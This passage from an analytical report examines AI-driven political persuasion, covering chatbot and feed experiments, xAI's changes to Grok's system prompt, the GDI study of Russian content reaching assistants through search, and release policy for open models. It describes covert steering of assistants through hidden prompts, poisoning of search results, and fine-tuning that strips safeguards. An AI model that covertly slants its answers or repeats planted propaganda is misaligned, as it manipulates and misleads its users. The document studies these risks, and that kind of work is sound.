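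Other operators, including those in Anthropic's report, used closed models even after good open ones had become available. Switching to open models seems easy for people with some technical skill, but many propagandists evidently see no need to do so until something goes wrong.

The operators of the agent campaigns that The New York Times reported in 2026 may have had a stronger reason to choose open models, because a refusal during an unattended run can stop the work or be posted publicly. Still, open models are not strictly necessary, since the Turkish company in Anthropic's report used Claude to build its software for running fake accounts.

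Investigators may find it harder to identify the models in future cases. They identified the models in these cases through unedited output, a television interview, an aggrieved employee and a police official who wanted help with writing. Better models will leave fewer telltale sentences in their output, and careful operators will not reveal their models in interviews. The operations should remain easier to find. Recorded Future traced many of CopyCop's sites because the operators had registered them in batches and put them on shared servers, and that method works whichever model wrote the articles.

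## Studies of persuasion by the owner of a central service

CopyCop had hundreds of websites and still depended on friendly influencers to get its stories read. The owner of a central service, such as a chat assistant or a social media feed, already has readers. If the owner wants to promote an opinion, or a government presses it to, the owner can change what the service shows those readers.

### Advantages over a covert operation

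Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on each chatbot conversation with a stranger. At that rate, an outsider would pay about $37 million for 10 million conversations. Users of a popular assistant already have that many conversations with it, and some of them pay its owner to do so.

Those users also tend to trust the assistant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more varied chatbots, cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when a chatbot presents them, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. The owner may also have months of a user's questions about work, health and politics. Tailoring added little in the *Science* experiments, so this history is probably more useful for deciding whom to try to persuade, and when, than for wording the argument.

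The owner of a central service can influence all its users with one change. Companies often steer an assistant with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software adds to every conversation and that users normally don't see. Changing a sentence in it takes minutes. An owner can also retrain the model, which is slower but leaves no written instruction for anyone to find.

A fake persona conceals who is speaking, whereas people who use an assistant know which company runs it but may not know that it favours one side. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An assistant that selects facts to favour a policy while its owner promises neutrality is closer to manipulation.

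The owner also takes risks that an anonymous propagandist avoids. Its name is on the product, its employees may reveal what it is doing, and any user may notice a strange answer and publish it. A government that controls the courts or the press could remove some of these risks.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by an assistant in an eight-week field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

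Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Those percentages count people who change sides, so they aren't comparable with persuasion effects on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers on that scale had a standard deviation of 28 points, the open conversation would have moved opinion by about 10 points, close to the 9.4-point average in the *Science* study. The open conversation worked about as well as expected from earlier research, so it is less likely that the covert effect was small because opinions were unusually hard to change among these participants or on this topic.

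The size of the covert effect is uncertain. If the three groups were equally large, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or as high as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range.

One likely reason for the difference is exposure. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Everyone who had the open conversation received the argument, but the covert chatbot had to wait until a user mentioned the policy. If only one user in ten did, and the covert argument moved those people as much as an open one would have, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly the measured figure. The measured figure would also fit if every user raised the topic and covert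 argument was only about a tenth as persuasive as open argument.

Covert arguments may also be weaker. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't spend nine minutes listing facts in favour of a tax, and in the earlier experiments the number of facts predicted persuasion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, but an ordinary informational conversation with a politically slanted model had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. Fading may also have contributed, since the effect of an argument from the second week could have worn off by the eighth.

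If the problem was too little exposure, an owner could have more success with covert steering by choosing subjects that people ask about every day, or by having the chatbot raise the subject itself. If the arguments were weak, more of them might add little.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate AI's threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates, but it applies less to users who ask an assistant which candidate has the better economic plan. These users have raised the topic themselves and want a full answer, so the assistant's owner has an opportunity to persuade them that is much closer to the one in the experiments.

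The experimental chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas an owner would push everyone in the same direction, including people who already agree and have little room to move. If 100 million users were evenly divided, persuading 1% of those who disagree would bring about 500,000 people to the owner's side. That would change the gap between the two sides by one percentage point, enough to decide only a very close vote, and only if people voted on that policy alone.

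*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* predicts that small nudges, such as selective facts and built-in assumptions, will add up to considerable influence. The experiment, which covered one policy over eight weeks, found little sign of this. Years of slanted answers on many subjects might have a different effect.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, and available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible by now. The argument is weaker for central services, because only a few companies run an assistant with a huge audience, and ordinary opinion polls are too imprecise to detect a shift of half a point.

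### Experiments with social media feeds

A feed's owner influences people by choosing which posts they see. Three experiments changed the feeds of real users without the platforms' cooperation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) switched X's algorithm on or off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) moved hostile political posts up or down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five new algorithms on X, Facebook and Reddit.

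| Experiment | People | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About 7 weeks in 2023 | Switching the algorithm on moved political views 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching it off had no detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days in 2024 | Fewer hostile posts made feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale; more made them 2.5 degrees colder |
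| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months in 2024 and 2025 | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations |

In 2023, X users could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use one or the other. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of the people told to switch later considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those told to switch were also more likely to view Zelenskyy negatively (41% compared with 33%). The algorithm did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other one.

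The researchers also found that the algorithmic feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological one, and liberal posts 3% more often. It showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists.

People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, so those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds after it was switched off. This helps explain why switching it off had no effect. Earlier experiments also switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that those experiments may have missed the algorithms' influence because it had already happened.

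The result has some weaknesses. It depends on 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, a minority who may react differently from other users. Democrats' views hardly changed. The 0.12 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21.

The experiment also can't show that X's owner, Elon Musk, intended the effect. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, so the political slant could be a side effect of choosing posts that get reactions, and an owner could influence opinion this way without trying to.

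Even so, the feed's effect was about three and a half times as large as the covert chatbot's. The two experiments measured different things, but exposure probably explains part of the gap. About half of the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, so users saw political content without having to bring up politics themselves.

Piccardi and colleagues show how an owner could adjust a feed much more precisely. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved about 85 flagged posts a day further down the feed for one group and added about 11 a day for another. Both changes shifted feelings by similar amounts, although the estimates are imprecise. 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X.

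Stray and colleagues used similar software for six months, compared with Piccardi's ten days. Some of their five algorithms favoured posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and one added articles from 95 credible news sources. Across all the algorithms, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. This effect was not clearly larger than Piccardi's, though the changes to the feeds were different and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Participants spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, so an owner could probably make such changes without losing many users.

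These two experiments tried to reduce hostility or measure its causes. A company could use the same technique to hide posts that criticise a candidate, but neither study measured how that would affect votes.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, is the clearest public example of an owner changing an assistant's political answers. It replies publicly on X when users tag it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes three changes to Grok's instructions.

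| 2025 | Change | How people noticed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Users asked Grok to show its reasoning | An employee thought it would help; xAI reversed it and said Musk was not involved |
| May | An order to give a specific response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball or taxes | An "unauthorized modification" |
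| July | Orders to treat the media's subjective viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims | Reporters read the published instructions; Grok then praised Hitler | Musk said Grok was too compliant with users |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reports. After the July incident, xAI apologised. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to an update on 7 July, removed old code and published the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* called xAI's explanation flimsy.

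These changes came to light because they were crude. The May instruction made Grok raise the subject unprompted, which the covert chatbot in the experiment could not do, and users noticed almost at once. Milder changes are harder to spot in a single answer, which could be an accident. Fortune (2025), for example, reports that users complained of a shift to the right in early July after Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

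The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes how New York Times reporters ran 41 political questions from NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, through Grok's API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the early July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

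Musk could change Grok's politics quickly but not precisely. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that, by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

There is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses lacked these instructions and gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Some changes closely followed Musk's complaints. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok once named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

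An assistant can also express its owner's views without being explicitly told to. xAI acknowledged that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

Grok's answers have continued to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position on abortion when first asked, and Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. Grok was also the only assistant in the audit whose answers about guns varied with the views on abortion that the user had revealed. An outsider who tests such an assistant from one account could miss answers that other users receive. The audit does not establish why Grok's behaviour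 changed, although the trend fits Musk's public statements.

An owner's intentions are also hard to infer from a slanted text. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, calls an Ohio governor "a longstanding pro-life advocate" when introducing his signing of an abortion law, while Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) considers three explanations for such differences, of which only the last points directly to the owner: the model might favour a party, exaggerate people's ideologies or reflect Musk's politics.

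None of this evidence measures whether Grok changed anyone's mind, because nobody randomly assigned X users to see different versions of it. The covert chatbot's small effect is a reason for caution about assuming that Grok had a large one. But many people tag Grok to ask whether a political claim is true, so they may be more exposed to a slant than the participants in that experiment were.

### Outsiders who use someone else's assistant

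Outsiders can also reach an assistant's audience if they get material into its search results. The person who runs CopyCop has said this is one of his aims. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested how often this works for claims that favour Russia.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and Mistral Large, whose French developer publishes the weights of many of its models. Both models searched the web for answers. GDI collected 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, and found that Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

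GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer did not endorse it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, which GDI counted as a repetition. In one of its answers, Mistral simply said yes. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one (about 20% of all 128 answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all 128). Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of its repetitions, compared with 20% for Mistral.

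GDI also built its questions from data voids, which are topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. A search on these topics may return little except propaganda, so the 70% figure doesn't describe how assistants answer ordinary questions about Ukraine. Few people may ever ask about Volnoye, but an operator could prompt such questions by spreading a rumour on social media and waiting for people to check it with an assistant.

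GDI may also have asked few separate questions. It asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If it asked every question eight times, the 128 answers come from only 16 questions, and the difference between the two models is less certain than it looks.

Two models are too few to show whether open or closed models are more vulnerable in general. Their nearly identical rates of repetition suggest that the weakness lies mainly in the pages the search finds. A self-hosted assistant that searched the same pages would have the same problem. Removing its search tool would keep it from picking up recent rumours, but also from reporting recent news.

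A central owner has one advantage, which is that it can block a site for all its users at once. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only 1 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other websites may have carried the same stories, although 34 answers are too few to be sure the list made no difference. An owner could also use this power to block legitimate critics.

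### Open models as a check on owners

Open models seem to offer some protection against this kind of power, both because anyone can inspect them and because anyone can switch to them, but the evidence supports a weaker claim than their advocates sometimes make.

The slant that The New York Times found in Grok came largely from the system prompt. Without that prompt, the model was close to its competitors, so someone who had downloaded and tested only the weights could have concluded that nothing was wrong. A company can publish a model and still run its own assistant with different instructions or on a retrained version of the model.

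Published instructions were more useful. The Verge reported the new wording of Grok's instructions on 7 July 2025, a day before its antisemitic replies. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests a way of auditing models for ideological bias, used the published prompt for Grok 4 as its neutral baseline. But publication did not prevent the replies, and The Decoder points out that xAI disclosed little about its training data or how it shaped the model's values.

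Access to the weights helps more when a slant comes from training. Researchers still have to ask the model questions, as they do with closed assistants, because nobody can read a political opinion directly from the weights. But with their own copy, they can repeat a test on an unchanged model, and the owner can't recognise the testers and give them special answers. They can also retrain the model to reduce the slant.

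It is hard to tell from a feed's source code how the feed affects opinion. X had published its source code a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, but they still needed thousands of participants to measure the feed's effect.

Switching also has limits. X users could choose the chronological feed for free, yet 76% of the participants had been using the default algorithmic feed. Many may have preferred it, and others may not have known that it had any political effect. In Piccardi's experiment, most people did not notice that their feed had changed. Among people who did leave the algorithmic feed, its influence had not detectably reversed after seven weeks. An assistant has no list of followed accounts to carry over, so its influence might fade faster after a switch.

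Someone who distrusts one company's assistant can also switch to another company's closed model. This requires no technical skill, and it works as long as the companies have different owners and slants. Open models would matter most if that competition failed, for instance because a government pressed every company in the country to promote the same view. The government could not alter copies of open models already on private computers.

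Open weights also make competition easier to maintain. A newspaper or university could offer an assistant based on a downloaded model without paying to train its own. Users would have to trust that institution, which could add its own system prompt. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes offering users chatbots with varied personas and notes that researchers know little about whether this would reduce bias or manipulation. A company that designed all the personas would still control them.

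Self-hosting removes the company from the conversation, but few people are likely to do it unless they already worry about manipulation. Even they would usually depend on a central service for current information, because their assistant would still need a search engine to find it.

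## Release decisions, government reports and laws

Developers and governments have had to decide about open release without most of the evidence described so far. Propaganda was the main worry in the first big decision, whether to release OpenAI's GPT-2, but in later decisions it has often been a lesser concern than fraud, hacking or competition with China.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and fake content on social media. OpenAI expected that other researchers could reproduce the full model, and wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences first. The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI had handled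 the announcement badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, because the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and shared the full model privately with outside researchers. The gaps between releases left time to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions.

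| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In another Cornell test, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked out some of the generated articles, as a propagandist would, so the result depends on that person's judgment as well as the model's ability.

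When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it said that the small rise in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version had made it more inclined to do so. But credibility had risen by 0.84 points since the May release, and most of that rise came with the August release. Credibility is also different from persuasion, and none of the partner studies OpenAI described measured whether GPT-2 changed anyone's opinion.

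OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so misuse was clearly possible. But GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. Propagandists may have had little use for it, in which case the lack of misuse doesn't show whether they would use better models.

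OpenAI could only have delayed the release of a model like GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher announced that he had replicated the model and planned to publish the result.

The delay produced the partner studies and a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to use alone. If machine-written posts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detection with human judgment and metadata, such as the time of a post and the account that made it.

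### The senators' letter about LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to approved researchers. Within days somebody had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk.

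The senators were worried about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, but did not mention influence operations. To show how the models differed, they gave the example of a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA wrote it.

The two models in this example differed in training as well as openness. OpenAI had post-trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and Meta appeared to have done little of the kind with LLaMA. A developer can publish an open model that refuses, although users can then remove the refusals. Blumenthal and Hawley argued more persuasively in the same letter that the owner of a centralised model can change it in response to abuse. They also acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT, that open models help safety researchers, and that closed ones could leave a few companies in charge of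 AI. They saw that last problem as one of competition and innovation, and did not ask whether such a company might influence its own users.

Among other things, they asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API, and whether it had tracked the model's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms. Meta was unusually well placed to look for such misuse because it owned Facebook and Instagram as well as the model. Despite the letter, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download and permitted most commercial uses.

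### The NTIA report

President Joe Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the result in July 2024. It based its analysis on marginal risk, and defined the term more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues had. According to NTIA's *Background*, a risk counts as marginal if it meets three conditions:

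- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for these models than for other technologies, including AI models with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that are already public.

These conditions suit a government deciding whether to restrict the next large release, since it can't recall the last one. They suit propaganda less well. In the *Science* experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion weights became about as persuasive as a much larger closed model once researchers added a reward model. NTIA's definition would exclude any harm, however large, that such a small model could cause equally well. NTIA did caution that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

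NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* described assessments as mixed on whether open models posed disinformation risks distinct from those of closed ones. NTIA accepted that people were already using open models to make disinformation, and that open models could let more people try. It also cited researchers who thought that the cost of production was not what held campaigns back. NTIA thought the important question was whether more material could overwhelm the platforms that distribute it, but left that question open. It also noted that there was little research on how people react to misinformation that comes directly from a chatbot.

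NTIA was much firmer about sexual images of children and fake sexual images of real people, concluding that open models had increased the marginal risk. Researchers had documented a sharp increase in both, most of the images came from open models, and there were more than investigators could handle. NTIA had no comparable evidence that the volume of propaganda was more than anyone could handle.

The result was less clear for political deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of politicians. NTIA thought open models had added some risk but perhaps not much, because closed models could make deepfakes too. In January 2024, for example, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice, made with a proprietary voice-cloning model, discouraged them from voting in the primary.

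NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. According to an NTIA fact sheet (2024), the government would fund research, maintain indicators for particular risks and set thresholds that might signal a change of policy.

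This was a reasonable response to mixed evidence, but monitoring is hardest where operators host models themselves. Whether reported cases reached a threshold would depend mostly on how good investigators were at finding them. NTIA also recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might come only after its release.

### American policy in 2026

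Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NTIA's advice against restrictions outlasted it. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess certain models before release. The request applies to models above a certain level of hacking ability. It is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

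Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House's reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan for carrying out the reviews, who said it would not cover these models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites people familiar with the plan who said that open models could face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. By mid-October the White House had still not published the plan, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it remains unclear which models the plan covers.

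The threshold, as these reports describe it, does not include persuasion, so a model that was exceptionally good at propaganda but mediocre at hacking would not be reviewed, whether it was open or closed.

Congress has worried more about where open models come from. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE through American phone networks, which later cost billions of dollars to remove. They recommended building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running and sharing information about threats.

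None of the report's five main findings is about influence operations. The most relevant one is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Those differences could include a political slant, which would put people who host their own models at risk of influence by the developer. This influence would be weaker than a company's influence through its own service, because the developer could not adjust the slant after the model was downloaded.

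As of mid-October, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, its main list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the US response as technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

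A broader ban would be difficult to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could implement one at all. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint for large models, but they offer less control over propaganda because an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes, fits on a memory stick and runs on a good home computer.

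### Amodei and the developers of open models

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but reports that he suggested safety tests for all powerful models, not only open ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if governments restricted its open competitors. Using the same test for all models would at least not exclude open ones automatically.

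If a closed model turned out to be unusually persuasive in testing, its owner could release it and watch for abuse. The developer of an open model with the same result could only retrain it, withhold it, or release it and accept the risk.

Companies that favour open models had made their case before Amodei wrote this. In comments that NTIA collected for its 2024 report, Meta asked the government to compare open models with both closed models and older technology. Databricks, a data company that had released its own open model, thought the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted the government to understand the marginal risk better before considering any specific policy. In December 2026, the alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models and pointed to lower costs across many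 industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a statement quoted by CSET, arguing that closed systems would soon "mediate everyone's digital diet" and that this was considerably more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. The senators had not compared the danger from owners with the danger from outsiders. Grok's changing instructions support LeCun's point that an owner can slant a service many people use. They do not show that the danger is greater, since nobody has measured Grok's effect on opinion, and eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had very little effect.

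CSET attributes much of the disagreement over open weights to differences in people's priorities. Someone who cares most about concentrated power and someone who cares most about misuse can accept the same facts and still want opposite policies.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, materially distorts their behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers effects as well as intentions, so a company can break it without meaning to manipulate anyone.

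Further rules apply to general-purpose models, which include large language models. Open models get some relief, as the table shows.

| Rule | Does it cover open models? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | Yes | February 2025 |
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | No, if the licence is free and open and the model poses no "systemic risk" | August 2025 |
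| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Yes | August 2025 |
| Risk assessment, risk reduction, incident reporting and security | Only for models with systemic risk, whether open or closed | August 2025 |

All of these rules now apply, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. Such an order would end access to a closed model, but copies of an open one would remain on private computers.

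The relief for open models applies only to those released under a free and open licence. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold uses computing power as a rough measure of how dangerous a model could be, but it is a poor measure of the danger from persuasion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, that took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses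 more than about a third of the original computing power, and fine-tuning a model for propaganda uses far less.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. One of the four systemic risks they must always assess is "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't detect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-model developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has the same legal duties.

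The ban on manipulative techniques probably deters companies more than covert operators. A company with offices and customers in Europe can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, whereas a Russian operator who hosts a downloaded model faces little risk of a fine. Even against a company, regulators would have to prove impaired decisions and significant harm, which would be difficult if an assistant had moved opinion on a tax policy by one percentage point over eight weeks.

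### How laboratories classify persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions. Both test each model for a list of dangerous abilities before releasing it, and they require stronger safeguards if it reaches a certain level.

OpenAI's first list of abilities to track, from December 2023, included persuasion. In 2024, its GPT-4o model barely reached the second of four risk levels for persuasion because of its written arguments. Overall, GPT-4o's texts were no more persuasive than those of professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. It now wanted to track only abilities that it could measure and that could cause severe new harm that was sudden or impossible to undo. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion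 through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. It was concerned that someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations over many interactions, causing severe harm. The company said the change put its research on manipulation by generative AI into practice.

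The evidence so far fits OpenAI's judgment about severity better. Experiments show real effects on opinion, but most fade, and no known influence operation has come close to the harm that OpenAI's threshold requires. But gradual political damage may be serious without reaching a threshold measured in deaths or dollars, so leaving persuasion off the list does not show that it is harmless.

OpenAI's reasons also apply much better to closed models, because it can enforce a ban on political campaigning and investigate influence operations only on its own service. In August 2025, four months after it changed the list, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so people can use private copies for politics without its permission. Its worst-case tests of these models covered biology and hacking, which were still on the list.

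OpenAI is still committed in Europe to assessing manipulation, because it signed the code of practice. Its own list now differs from the European one in how this ability is treated.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that can't watch how people use an open model can try to make the model itself safer. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the methods for this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026).

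One approach is to train the model to resist later changes, but so far this offers weak protection. In independent tests, the best such safeguards survive only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might break it in minutes for tens of dollars, a trivial expense for an operation that already pays for accounts and staff.

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has worked better in some areas. Several teams greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Success depends on the details, and one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific or technical field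 can create a lasting safeguard, while filtering to prevent simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests, does not.

Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Persuasion seems harder still to remove. A developer could filter out known propaganda, but a persuasive model mostly needs to write clearly, follow an argument and know many facts about the subject. In the *Science* experiments, supplying facts was the most effective strategy. Imitating thousands of successful persuasive conversations made no measurable difference, so removing similar ones from the training data might not make a model much less persuasive. Removing the facts would reduce its persuasiveness more, but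 would also leave it unable to explain a budget or help a student with an essay on immigration.

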